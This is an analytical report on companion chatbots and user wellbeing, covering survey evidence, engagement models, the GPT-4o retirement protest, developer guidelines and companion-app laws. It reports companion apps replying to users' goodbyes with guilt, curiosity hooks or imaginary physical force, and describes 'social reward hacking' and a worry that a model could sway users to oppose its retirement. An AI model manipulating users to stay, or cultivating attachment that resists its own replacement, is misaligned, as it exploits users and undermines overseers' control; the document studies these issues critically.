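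It is somewhat generous to read that figure, as people often do, as showing that nearly two-thirds of users benefited. The most common outcome was using Replika as a friend or companion, because it was always available, didn't judge or was good to talk to. Many of these students also described feeling less anxious or more supported, but the category mostly records a way of using the app. It was the only outcome for 272 students. Excluding them leaves 365, or about 36% of the sample, who reported something more specific, such as help resembling therapy or a change in how they behaved.

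Thirty students, about 3%, said without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that at least once Replika had almost certainly been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

These accounts deserve to be taken seriously. Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests that people explain their behaviour most accurately when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and a conversation during a crisis is both. The students also had no obvious reason to volunteer the information, and each got a $20 gift card whatever they wrote.

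A student can report that they were in danger, opened Replika and felt calmer, but they can't observe whether a friend, a helpline or an hour's sleep would have worked as well. It is also unclear which part of Replika helped. At the time, the app combined AI-generated replies with scripts by clinical psychologists, and it referred people to a crisis line when they used words associated with suicide or depression. That referral may have saved the lives of some of the thirty students, and a chatbot without one might not have helped them.

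The survey can't show how common such benefits are, because of who answered it. Maples and colleagues selected people at random from a list of app users, but those who replied had chosen to spend up to an hour writing about Replika. The one-month rule excluded anyone who had tried the app, found it useless or upsetting, and deleted it within a few weeks. The survey also couldn't include anyone who had turned to Replika in a crisis and died. The researchers warn about selection bias and call for further study before anyone draws conclusions about how well such apps work.

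The accounts are compatible with the UK trials, which found no average benefit, because even a large effect on 3% of people, good or bad, would barely change the average. A developer therefore can't dismiss the thirty students because the average effect of warmth was zero, or cite them as evidence that a warm companion is good for most people.

The students' accounts can show that some people rely on these products when they are in danger. That makes it reckless for a company to withdraw a companion overnight, or to have it suddenly respond coldly whenever a conversation becomes emotional. A single credible account of harm is likewise a good reason to look for others like it, including among users who say they are happy with the app. One student in the same survey, for example, felt dependent on Replika for their mental health.

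## Which preferences should count when engagement and wellbeing diverge

People can like a chatbot and keep returning to it without becoming better off, so a developer sometimes has to choose between what users want and what helps them. "What users want" is ambiguous, because what people say they want, what they habitually do and what they would want after careful thought can conflict.

Suppose Petra has now lived in her new city for two years. She talks to her ship's captain for about an hour every night and is content with her life. She sees friends twice a month, down from twice a week. Should the app do anything about this?

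### Four standards for one contented user

Petra says she wants a good story, and a developer could go by that. She is an adult, she knows far more about her life than the company does, and she can complain if it ignores her. But her answer doesn't settle which preferences should count, because nobody asked whether she wanted entertainment if it meant seeing her friends less. Her reason for opening the app also doesn't show how she wants to spend every evening.

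The developer could instead go by what Petra keeps doing. She gives up an hour a night to use the app, which may be better evidence of what she wants than a questionnaire answer, and behavior can reveal wants that people forget or won't admit. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the assumption that choices show what people want. But people often keep doing things they are trying to stop, and the app itself influences how long she stays.

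A third option is to count **what Petra would endorse after informed, unhurried thought**. This still relies on her own judgment but discounts impulses she regrets. But nobody can observe those preferences directly, and a company could justify almost anything by claiming to know what she would think if she thought harder.

Finally, the developer could go by **what measurably does her good**. Someone can be content while slowly becoming isolated, and a wellbeing scale might detect this before she notices. But the result depends on which scale is chosen. The change in Petra's life would register as a loss on a measure of time spent with friends, even if she had found most of those evenings dull.

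Petra's answers and habits are both reasons to leave things as they are, but we don't yet know what she would think on reflection or whether she is worse off.

### When longer use is worth less

Even a company that cares only about its users' happiness can harm them by relying on their behaviour to judge what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party where a guest empties a bowl of crisps. The host refills it, though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had contained salad.

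Their mathematical model treats a user as two decision-makers, an impulsive system that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a deliberate system that thinks ahead. They designed it for feeds of posts or videos, but we can apply it to Petra by treating each exchange with the captain as one item. After each exchange, the impulsive system may carry her straight into the next, and the deliberate system can decide whether to leave only if that doesn't happen.

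The model uses four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an exchange while she still wants to be there.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each exchange, that she still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an exchange draws her into another one whether or not she wants it. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

On average, Petra wants 1/(1 − *q*) exchanges, and each is worth *v* − *W* more to her than the alternative. Once she has had enough, she stays for another *p*/(1 − *p*) exchanges, which give her nothing and cost her *W* each. This gives two formulas:

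- average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- average net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If *q* is 0.8, *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, Petra wants five exchanges a night and gains five points from them. The table shows what happens as the company makes the captain harder to stop talking to and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Unwanted exchanges | Session length | Net value to Petra |
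|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 if she came | 0, because she stays away | 0 (−4 if she came) |

A company tracking session length would see sessions with Petra, its most engaged user, grow from five exchanges to nine while the value she got from visiting fell by four-fifths. She would accept at most ten exchanges, at which point visiting is worth nothing to her. If the company made sessions any longer, she would suddenly quit.

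But longer sessions can also be better. If the change that raised *p* to 0.5 also improved the stories, so that *v* rose to 2.4, Petra would still stay for six exchanges but gain six points instead of four. The company couldn't tell these two cases apart by session length alone.

Sessions can also become longer and less valuable without any impulsive behaviour. Suppose the captain tells less of the story in each exchange, so that *q* is 0.9, *v* is 1.4 and *p* is zero. Petra now chooses to stay for ten exchanges and gains only four points. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done.

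The model assumes that the deliberate system's preferences are the person's real ones. But someone who plans to work all evening and instead spends it laughing with a friend may have been right to give in. The model also assumes that people know what a typical visit is worth and stay away when visiting would leave them worse off, so it can't represent a person who keeps returning to an app that harms them.

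Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways for a company to find out whether users stay because they want more or only on impulse. It could ask people how long they had meant to stay, or insert a break. People who still want more will usually carry on after a break, while those staying only on impulse will often leave.

### Paying people to put their phones down

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment that measured the gap between how much people plan to use their phones and how much they do. The experiment studied social media and web browsing, not chatbots, but a company that makes companion chatbots could use the same method. In 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and had them install an app that recorded their screen time.

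Some participants could use the app to set daily limits. These took effect the following day, so people chose them without the temptation they would feel when the limits applied. Nobody had to set a limit, but 89% did, and average social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. Someone who always stuck to their plans would have little reason to pay for a way to restrict themselves.

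The researchers also paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes below the control group's, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit.

Using an economic model fitted to these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems accounted for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The amount ranged from under ten minutes for 22% of people to over 100 minutes for 13%. The researchers had guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, so a limit hidden in a settings menu would probably have a much smaller effect.

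Something can still be valuable to people who use it more than they intended. The researchers estimated that this overuse cost about $4.62 per person over three weeks, while estimates of the total value people get from social media are much higher. The payments improved overall wellbeing by only 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant.

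Petra's app could ask her at lunchtime how long she would like to talk that night. If she chose half an hour and was glad when the captain stopped, much of her usual hour was probably impulse. But she is a contented user and might well choose the full hour, in which case her plans would match her behaviour.

In that case, the experiment's method would detect no self-control problem, but her friendships could still be suffering. A limit can reveal a conflict between what someone plans and what they do, but not whether the plan is good. People may also turn down a limit because they don't see that they need it. Participants in the phone experiment consistently underestimated their future use.

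### Which Petra should do the reflecting?

Petra is happy with her present life, but she might have been dismayed if we had described it to her before she downloaded the app. Any claim of *endorsement on reflection* therefore needs to specify when the person is reflecting. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper, judges what has happened to a person by the preferences they hold at the end, and acknowledges that the result depends on when one asks.

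Later preferences often deserve more weight, because people learn from experience. Many new parents, for example, see their friends less but wouldn't go back to life before children. But a company could also win users' later approval by changing what they want. In the UK trials, a month with a warm chatbot increased people's interest in AI companionship. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that emotionally engaging behaviour by an AI predicted whether people would later prefer an AI or a human for discussing personal issues.

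How a company asks can also influence the answer. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that preferences in unfamiliar situations tend to form while people reflect, rather than already existing in full. Petra might reach different conclusions on the same evening if she were asked "Do you value your time with the captain?" or "Do you miss your friends?"

A developer can reduce these problems but not solve them. It could ask new users which changes in their lives they would consider a bad sign, then, six months later, show them their answers and a record of their use. It should ask these questions outside the story, since Petra may not want to disappoint the captain. If she still approves after seeing both, her approval counts for much more than a high rating at the end of a chat.

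### The case for leaving her alone

Adults routinely let friendships lapse for things they care about more, and Petra doesn't owe the company an explanation for preferring the captain. If she had taken up marathon running or fallen in love with a colleague, she might also see her friends twice a month, and few people would want a running-shoe company to bring it up with her.

Developers may also share the prejudice that leads some people to hide their AI relationships. A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* watched videos mocking people who seek emotional support from AI and began to doubt whether it was all right for her to do so. A chatbot that treated every wish for company as a symptom would add to such doubts. *'My Dataset of Love'* (2025), by contrast, found no evidence of stigma among interviewees who enthusiastically shared their AI romances on social media, though people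 who felt ashamed would be less likely to post about theirs.

Other people's disapproval may cause some of the isolation that researchers associate with chatbots. In interviews by Yuan and colleagues, one user said family and friends had complained about the user talking to chatbots too much, and the researchers suggest that stigma can make users reach out to others less. If Petra sees her friends less because they laugh at the captain, making the captain colder won't lead her to see them more.

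The evidence of harm is also modest on average. Warmth made no detectable difference to wellbeing in the UK trials, and heavier use over a year was only very weakly linked to later wellbeing among Character.AI users. Zhao and colleagues found that people became slightly less lonely without AI assistants, but they enrolled only people who agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone who would have wanted more money to do so.

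Small average effects are a good reason not to override everyone's preferences, but they can conceal serious harm to a few people. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that 28 days may be too short for emotional wellbeing to change measurably, and Petra's friendships faded over two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on companions' effects mixed, and says the effects seem to depend on the user, the design and the pattern of use. A developer can't conclude from this evidence that Petra is one of the people being harmed.

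### What GPT-4o's users lost

Intervening can also do harm, as OpenAI found when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. In September, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

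*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. One user had named their companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another regretted not getting to say goodbye.

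Many were angry about losing the choice itself. One user compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to appeal to users' rights (28% versus 15%), though some link is unsurprising because the two ideas are closely related.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) is a larger study covering the period up to March 2026. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts and used a language model to classify them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship. About 31% cited how GPT-4o talked, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a post could have two reasons.

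These are the protesters' stated motives. Users who preferred GPT-5, or barely noticed the change, had no reason to use the hashtag. Neither study measured wellbeing before and after the removal, so we don't know how long the grief lasted or whether some people were eventually better off.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes a less sympathetic view, that the protest was grief rather than a rational assessment of what the new model could do. It cites a researcher's warning that a model can influence users so strongly that they oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety concern in itself. That is possible, but people also protest when a council closes a good library. If a company treats every objection as a symptom of dependence, users have no way to tell it that it has made a mistake.

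The protests are better evidence about how to withdraw a companion than about whether to build another like it. Lai recommends archives, optional continued access and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. A developer who decides that a personality makes people too attached could stop offering it to new users while giving existing users much longer than two weeks.

### Keeping people who have said goodbye

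The argument for leaving Petra alone is weaker if the company has been influencing her choice. In their paper on "socioaffective alignment", Kirk and colleagues argue that developers should fit AI to human goals while allowing for the ways an AI and its user change each other. They warn of "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape people's preferences and perceptions, achieving short-term targets such as longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of long-term wellbeing. Training a model to win approval can produce this behavior by accident.

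Kirk and colleagues identify three conflicts within a person, all of which apply to Petra. Her wishes tonight may conflict with her interests next year, the captain may influence choices that ought to be her own, and his company may replace that of her friends. The paper draws on a psychological theory that people need competence, autonomy and close relationships. That theory gives developers more to consider than pleasure, but it doesn't resolve cases where respecting Petra's autonomy means letting her friendships fade.

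*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides more direct evidence that companies' products influence how long people stay. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six companion apps, exchange four messages with a character and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye tried to keep the user there through guilt, curiosity, pressure or imaginary physical force, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None of the replies on the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, did this.

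The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but the users were simulated, so the percentages show how the apps behave, not how often people encounter such replies. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the companies had designed the behaviour or it had emerged from training.

They then tested whether the tactics work in an experiment where 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received a randomly assigned reply. After a neutral reply, they sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot wrote that it wanted "to say one more thing" before they went, they sent 3.6 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The abstract reports an increase of up to 14 times, though these averages imply nearly 16. The ratio is so large partly because hardly anyone stayed after a neutral reply, and the difference in time was about 82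 seconds.

The "one more thing" message kept people chatting by making them curious, while pushier replies made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, including one participant who suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST" when the chatbot wrote that it had grabbed them by the arm.

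In the two-system model, Petra uses the deliberate system when she decides she has had enough and says goodbye. The captain's hook makes her more likely to stay anyway. An extra 82 seconds wouldn't do her much harm, but if it happened every night, it would add up to about eight hours a year, all of which would look like engagement to the company.

We also can't rely on users to punish companies for this. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed people one of the replies and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, answers averaged 74 for the arm-grabbing reply and 46 for a neutral one. "One more thing", the tactic that kept people longest, averaged 43, so people said they were no more likely to quit over it than over a neutral reply.

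### Removing pressure before overriding anyone

A developer doesn't need to settle the debate about paternalism to remove these hooks. Petra has said she wants to leave, the hook doesn't make staying more enjoyable, and she probably wouldn't approve of it if someone explained how it worked. The only evidence in its favour is her behaviour, which the hook produced.

Allcott and colleagues propose a test for other features. A feature is addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. It is merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. A company could apply this test to the captain's cliffhangers by letting users turn them off the day before. Some users would keep the cliffhangers because they enjoy them, and the company would have no reason to take them away from those users.

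Petra might still talk to the captain for an hour every night after the app removes the features designed to keep her talking, offers a limit and shows her how her evenings have changed. If she says she would like to see more of her friends, the model can help her arrange it and might suggest a night off. If she says she is happy as she is, the developer has little basis for overruling her, because it doesn't know that she is worse off and the average effects are too small to justify assuming so.

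But if she were in danger, or had stopped eating properly or going to work, the model should raise the problem even though she came for a story, because the possible harm would be much greater than that of an unwelcome question. Seeing friends twice a month is far less serious, so the app could reasonably ask her about it once, outside the story, and then accept her answer until something changes.

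## How developers' guidelines and laws treat users' stated purposes

Anthropic and OpenAI have published guidelines on how far their models should go along with what users say they want. Both companies treat a stated purpose as a good reason to act, though signs of harm can outweigh it. Laws on companion chatbots mostly apply regardless of the user's purpose.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

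Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document about the model's values and behaviour, in training Claude. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues ask Claude to consider what a person wants right now, the goal behind the request and the person's long-term wellbeing, while respecting the person's right to make their own decisions.

Under Anthropic's guidelines, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case relying on Claude for it is fine. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

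A user's stated purpose can change what Claude does. Someone who only wants to vent can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, and Claude should comply unless there are signs of risk. Anthropic also doesn't require Claude to make the suggestion. The Decoder reports that the company gives "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a rule that can backfire. Anthropic worries that a model trained to follow such a rule even when doing so doesn't help may learn to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs.

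Askell and colleagues want people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who is good for them, and not out of compulsion. This is a sensible aim, but Claude can't easily tell which is happening, because people come back in both cases.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, in which every rule has a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a "root" rule. Users can override a "user" rule by asking explicitly, and a "guideline" with only a hint. In OpenAI's example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear. How much a stated purpose can change the model's behavior therefore depends on the level of the rule it conflicts with.

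The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* had a rule called "Respect real-world ties." The model had to support the user's connections to the wider world, even if the user saw it as a companion, and it could not take part in a relationship that undermined the user's capacity or desire for relationships with people. Because the rule was at root level, neither a user who said they had only come for fun nor a company building a companion app on OpenAI's models could override it.

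In one example, a user is developing romantic feelings for the model and asks if that is okay. The approved reply warmly says it is, provided the feelings don't affect the user's relationships or make the user withdraw from what matters to them. The forbidden reply claims a special connection and says the model sees the user "like they never could". The model can easily avoid such claims, but withdrawal from other people is much harder to detect because the model has only what the user tells it.

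OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. But he quotes a new passage on conflicts between what people want now and what they would want after thinking about it. OpenAI tells the model to consider how the user might respond to more information or time, and to raise such points where appropriate, for example before the user sends an angry email. The model must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

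This limits what a company can justify by claiming to know what users would want on reflection. Petra's model could mention her friends, but it couldn't end her story early on the grounds that she would, on reflection, prefer to see them.

The new Spec also has rules for using memories and past conversations, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarises:

- A request made in one context isn't a lasting preference unless the user says so.
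- The model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred.
- An inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.
- When something is unclear or sensitive, the model should state its assumption or ask.

If a user says in March that a role-play is just for fun, the model shouldn't assume in June that fun is still the only reason. That fits the evidence that people's reasons change. But the model would also have to ask before dropping the role-play on the assumption that the user would now prefer to be out with friends.

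I see a possible weakness in how the new Spec treats style.

OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style rules, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer. Warmth is partly style, so a model that adapts to each user could gradually adopt the moderate warmth that made people most attached in the UK trials. But OpenAI tells the model not to assume that people want a one-sided answer just because they might like it. That rule applies more clearly to opinions than to simulated affection.

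Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A hobby that slowly crowds out the rest of someone's life is one of those cases.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also commits to optimising for benefit to users, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To do this, it needs a better measure of benefit than session length.

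Companies that sell companionship instead advertise unconditional support. Replika, for example, has long promised a companion that is "always on your side", which is a problem when the user is wrong.

### Do the models follow the guidelines?

These documents describe how companies want their models to behave, which isn't always how they do behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). When OpenAI tested compliance with all the text-based parts of an earlier Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Those scores cover everything from honesty to formatting, so they reveal little about attachment. Anthropic has published tests of how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, and of how often it flatters users, but those tests don't measure attachment either.

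OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) defines emotional reliance as a worrying pattern of use, such as when someone seems exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This definition depends on how the attachment harms the person, not on why they use ChatGPT.

OpenAI trained an updated GPT-5 to encourage real-world connection in these conversations and measured the result in three ways.

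| Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real ChatGPT conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | About 80% fewer undesired replies |
| Ratings by clinicians (507 in the sample) | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| Automated scoring of over 1,000 difficult conversations | The previous GPT-5 | 97% of replies as desired, up from 50% |

The clinicians' ratings suggest that the problem is further from solved than the 97% score implies. They found that the new model still gave 58% as many undesired replies as GPT-4o. If the new model's true failure rate on difficult conversations were 3%, GPT-4o's would have been only about 5%, a tenth of the rate for the GPT-5 model that replaced it. That is hard to believe, given GPT-4o's flattery episode. The two tests may have used different conversations, and the automated scoring may also have been more lenient than the clinicians.

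Clinicians don't always agree on what a good reply is. Across OpenAI's mental-health topics, they reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and reported the scores, and it didn't measure whether users were better off afterwards.

In one of OpenAI's examples of the policy, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to, not replace, the good things people give them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. The question is the best part because the answer could reveal, for example, that the user was joking or that they have been bullied for years. A user who was joking may still find the rest of the reply preachy.

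OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment, far below the 5% to 10% of online American adults who described some kind of attachment in Elon's poll. OpenAI was looking for more serious cases, and people can be attached without showing it in a given week's messages.

Small detection errors could also distort the estimate because the behaviour is so rare. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those mistakes would account for two-thirds of the 0.15%. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

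### What triggers a legal duty

California has enacted SB 243, and New York has enacted a law on AI companions. China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final rules may differ from the draft described here.

| | California's SB 243 | New York's companion law | China's draft rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Products covered** | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship | Systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship | Services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally |
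| **Duties based on age** | Break reminders every three hours and limits on sexual content for known minors | None | A mode for minors, and a guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
| **Duties based on the user's condition** | Crisis referral if the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Crisis referral if the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Assessing emotions and dependence, and stepping in when there are signs of addiction |
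| **Date** | Took effect 1 January 2026 | Took effect 5 November 2025 | Published for comment December 2025 |

None of these duties depends on why a person uses the product. This is sensible for crisis referrals, and it means a company can't avoid its duties by having users tick "entertainment" when they sign up.

The laws do consider the *product's* purpose. New York exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. The maker of a general assistant might argue that this exemption covers its product, yet about three-quarters of the social AI users surveyed by Sahandi and Banks named a general-purpose model as their companion. California's definition suits these users better because it depends on what a chatbot can do. California also exempts characters in video games, but only if they stick to the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health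 or self-harm, so calling a companion app a game isn't enough to exempt it.

Age is easier to act on than motive or dependence, though a company first has to find out how old a user is. Developers also use age in their own policies. OpenAI gives teenagers stronger safeguards and more encouragement to seek offline support when a conversation becomes risky, and Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025. But these age rules don't protect adults, and most of the evidence on companionship and wellbeing discussed so far comes from adults.

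Of the three, only China's draft would require companies to look for dependence before a crisis. It would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. But to assess dependence, a company has to monitor how people feel, which many users would find more objectionable than the chatbot itself. California's legislators considered a less intrusive approach in an early version of SB 243, which would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot. A regulator could check compliance with that restriction without reading anyone's conversations, but legislators removed it before the bill passed.

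### "Just for fun", three months later

Suppose Leo, who is 29, starts a role-play about a besieged city in March. He tells the model that the role-play is just for fun and asks it never to break character. In April he says he cancelled dinner with a friend to finish a battle. In May the app goes down for an evening, and the next day he writes that he felt sick and kept checking until it came back.

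California's law would require almost nothing of the developer in Leo's case, because he is an adult who knows he is talking to a machine and hasn't mentioned suicide or self-harm. New York's would require regular reminders that the character isn't human, which Leo already knows, and the developer would have to decide what else to do.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 users who all say they came for fun, 500 are emotionally dependent after three months. During those months, 30% of the dependent users mention cancelling plans for the chatbot, as do 10% of the other 9,500. 40% of the dependent users and 4% of the others mention distress at an outage. The example assumes for now that the two signs are independent within each group.

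| What the user has mentioned | Dependent | Not dependent | Share who are dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known yet | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Cancelled plans | 150 | 950 | 14% |
| Distress at an outage | 200 | 380 | 34% |
| Both | 60 | 38 | 61% |

If the model follows only the stated motive, it stays in character throughout. This is right for 95% of these users, who get the uninterrupted story they asked for. But it misses all of the 500, however much they reveal. If Leo wrote that he had lost his job because of the siege story, the model would simply continue the story.

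Judged only by engagement, Leo looks like a success. He gave up a dinner to keep playing and came straight back after the outage. A model trained to produce more of such behavior might have a character tell him how lost she was without him. Its mistakes would be worst for the users in the most trouble, because distress at being without the app predicts fairly well that a user will return.

**If the model follows only risk signs**, it intervenes as soon as either one appears. It would interrupt 1,582 people, 290 of them dependent and 1,292 not, so more than four in five interventions would be false alarms. It would also miss 210 dependent users who mentioned neither sign. Some of the false alarms would come from fiction, as when Leo's character cancels a banquet. People who get a lecture each time they mention their private lives may also stop mentioning them, leaving the model with less evidence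 about who needs help.

If the model starts from Leo's stated motive and revises it, it takes him at his word in March and plays the game. In April there is about a 14% chance that he is dependent, which doesn't justify stopping the story. The model could end the battle naturally, without a cliffhanger, and perhaps ask whether he has rearranged the dinner. After the outage the chance is about 61%, and the model should step out of the story. It could mention the dinner and the bad evening, and ask whether the game is still just fun.

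A 61% chance justifies asking Leo a question but not locking him out, since about four in ten people in his position are fine. If he says he was ill that evening anyway, the model can go back to the siege. If he admits he is worried, it can help him plan shorter sessions and get in touch with his friend. If he tells it to stop asking, it should stop unless something new happens.

This approach also leads to mistakes. Only 60 of the 500 dependent users show both signs, so a model that responded only after seeing both would miss 88% of them. The light question in April is therefore important, even though most people who get it won't need it. The 61% may also be too high, because a single bad month could make someone cancel plans and take an outage badly without being dependent. A model that starts by accepting "just for fun" may also discount later evidence for too long.

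It also needs a memory of earlier conversations. A model that starts each conversation afresh would see the cancelled dinner or the bad evening, but never both, so its estimate for Leo would never rise above 34%. Using one long conversation doesn't solve this. OpenAI warned in the 2025 Spec that when a ChatGPT conversation gets too long, the model loses part of it and the user may not know which part. After three months, the missing part could be the cancelled dinner or the request to stay in character.

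If the model had a memory, the app would hold a record of Leo's private life that he never agreed to when he signed up for a game. The record could leak, or the company could use it to offer him a subscription when he is least able to refuse. He should at least be able to see and delete it. According to KIberblick, OpenAI's new rules also require the model to answer fully and accurately if he asks how it used his information.

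The app could avoid some of this by asking for permission at the start. When Leo says he has come for fun, it could ask whether he would like to be told if the game seems to be crowding out other things. Many people would probably say yes in March, and if Leo did, he would have asked for the question he gets in May. To reach users who say no, or whose model has no memory, the company could ask everyone the same short question after an outage: how was the evening without the app? It could do this without reading or storing any conversations.
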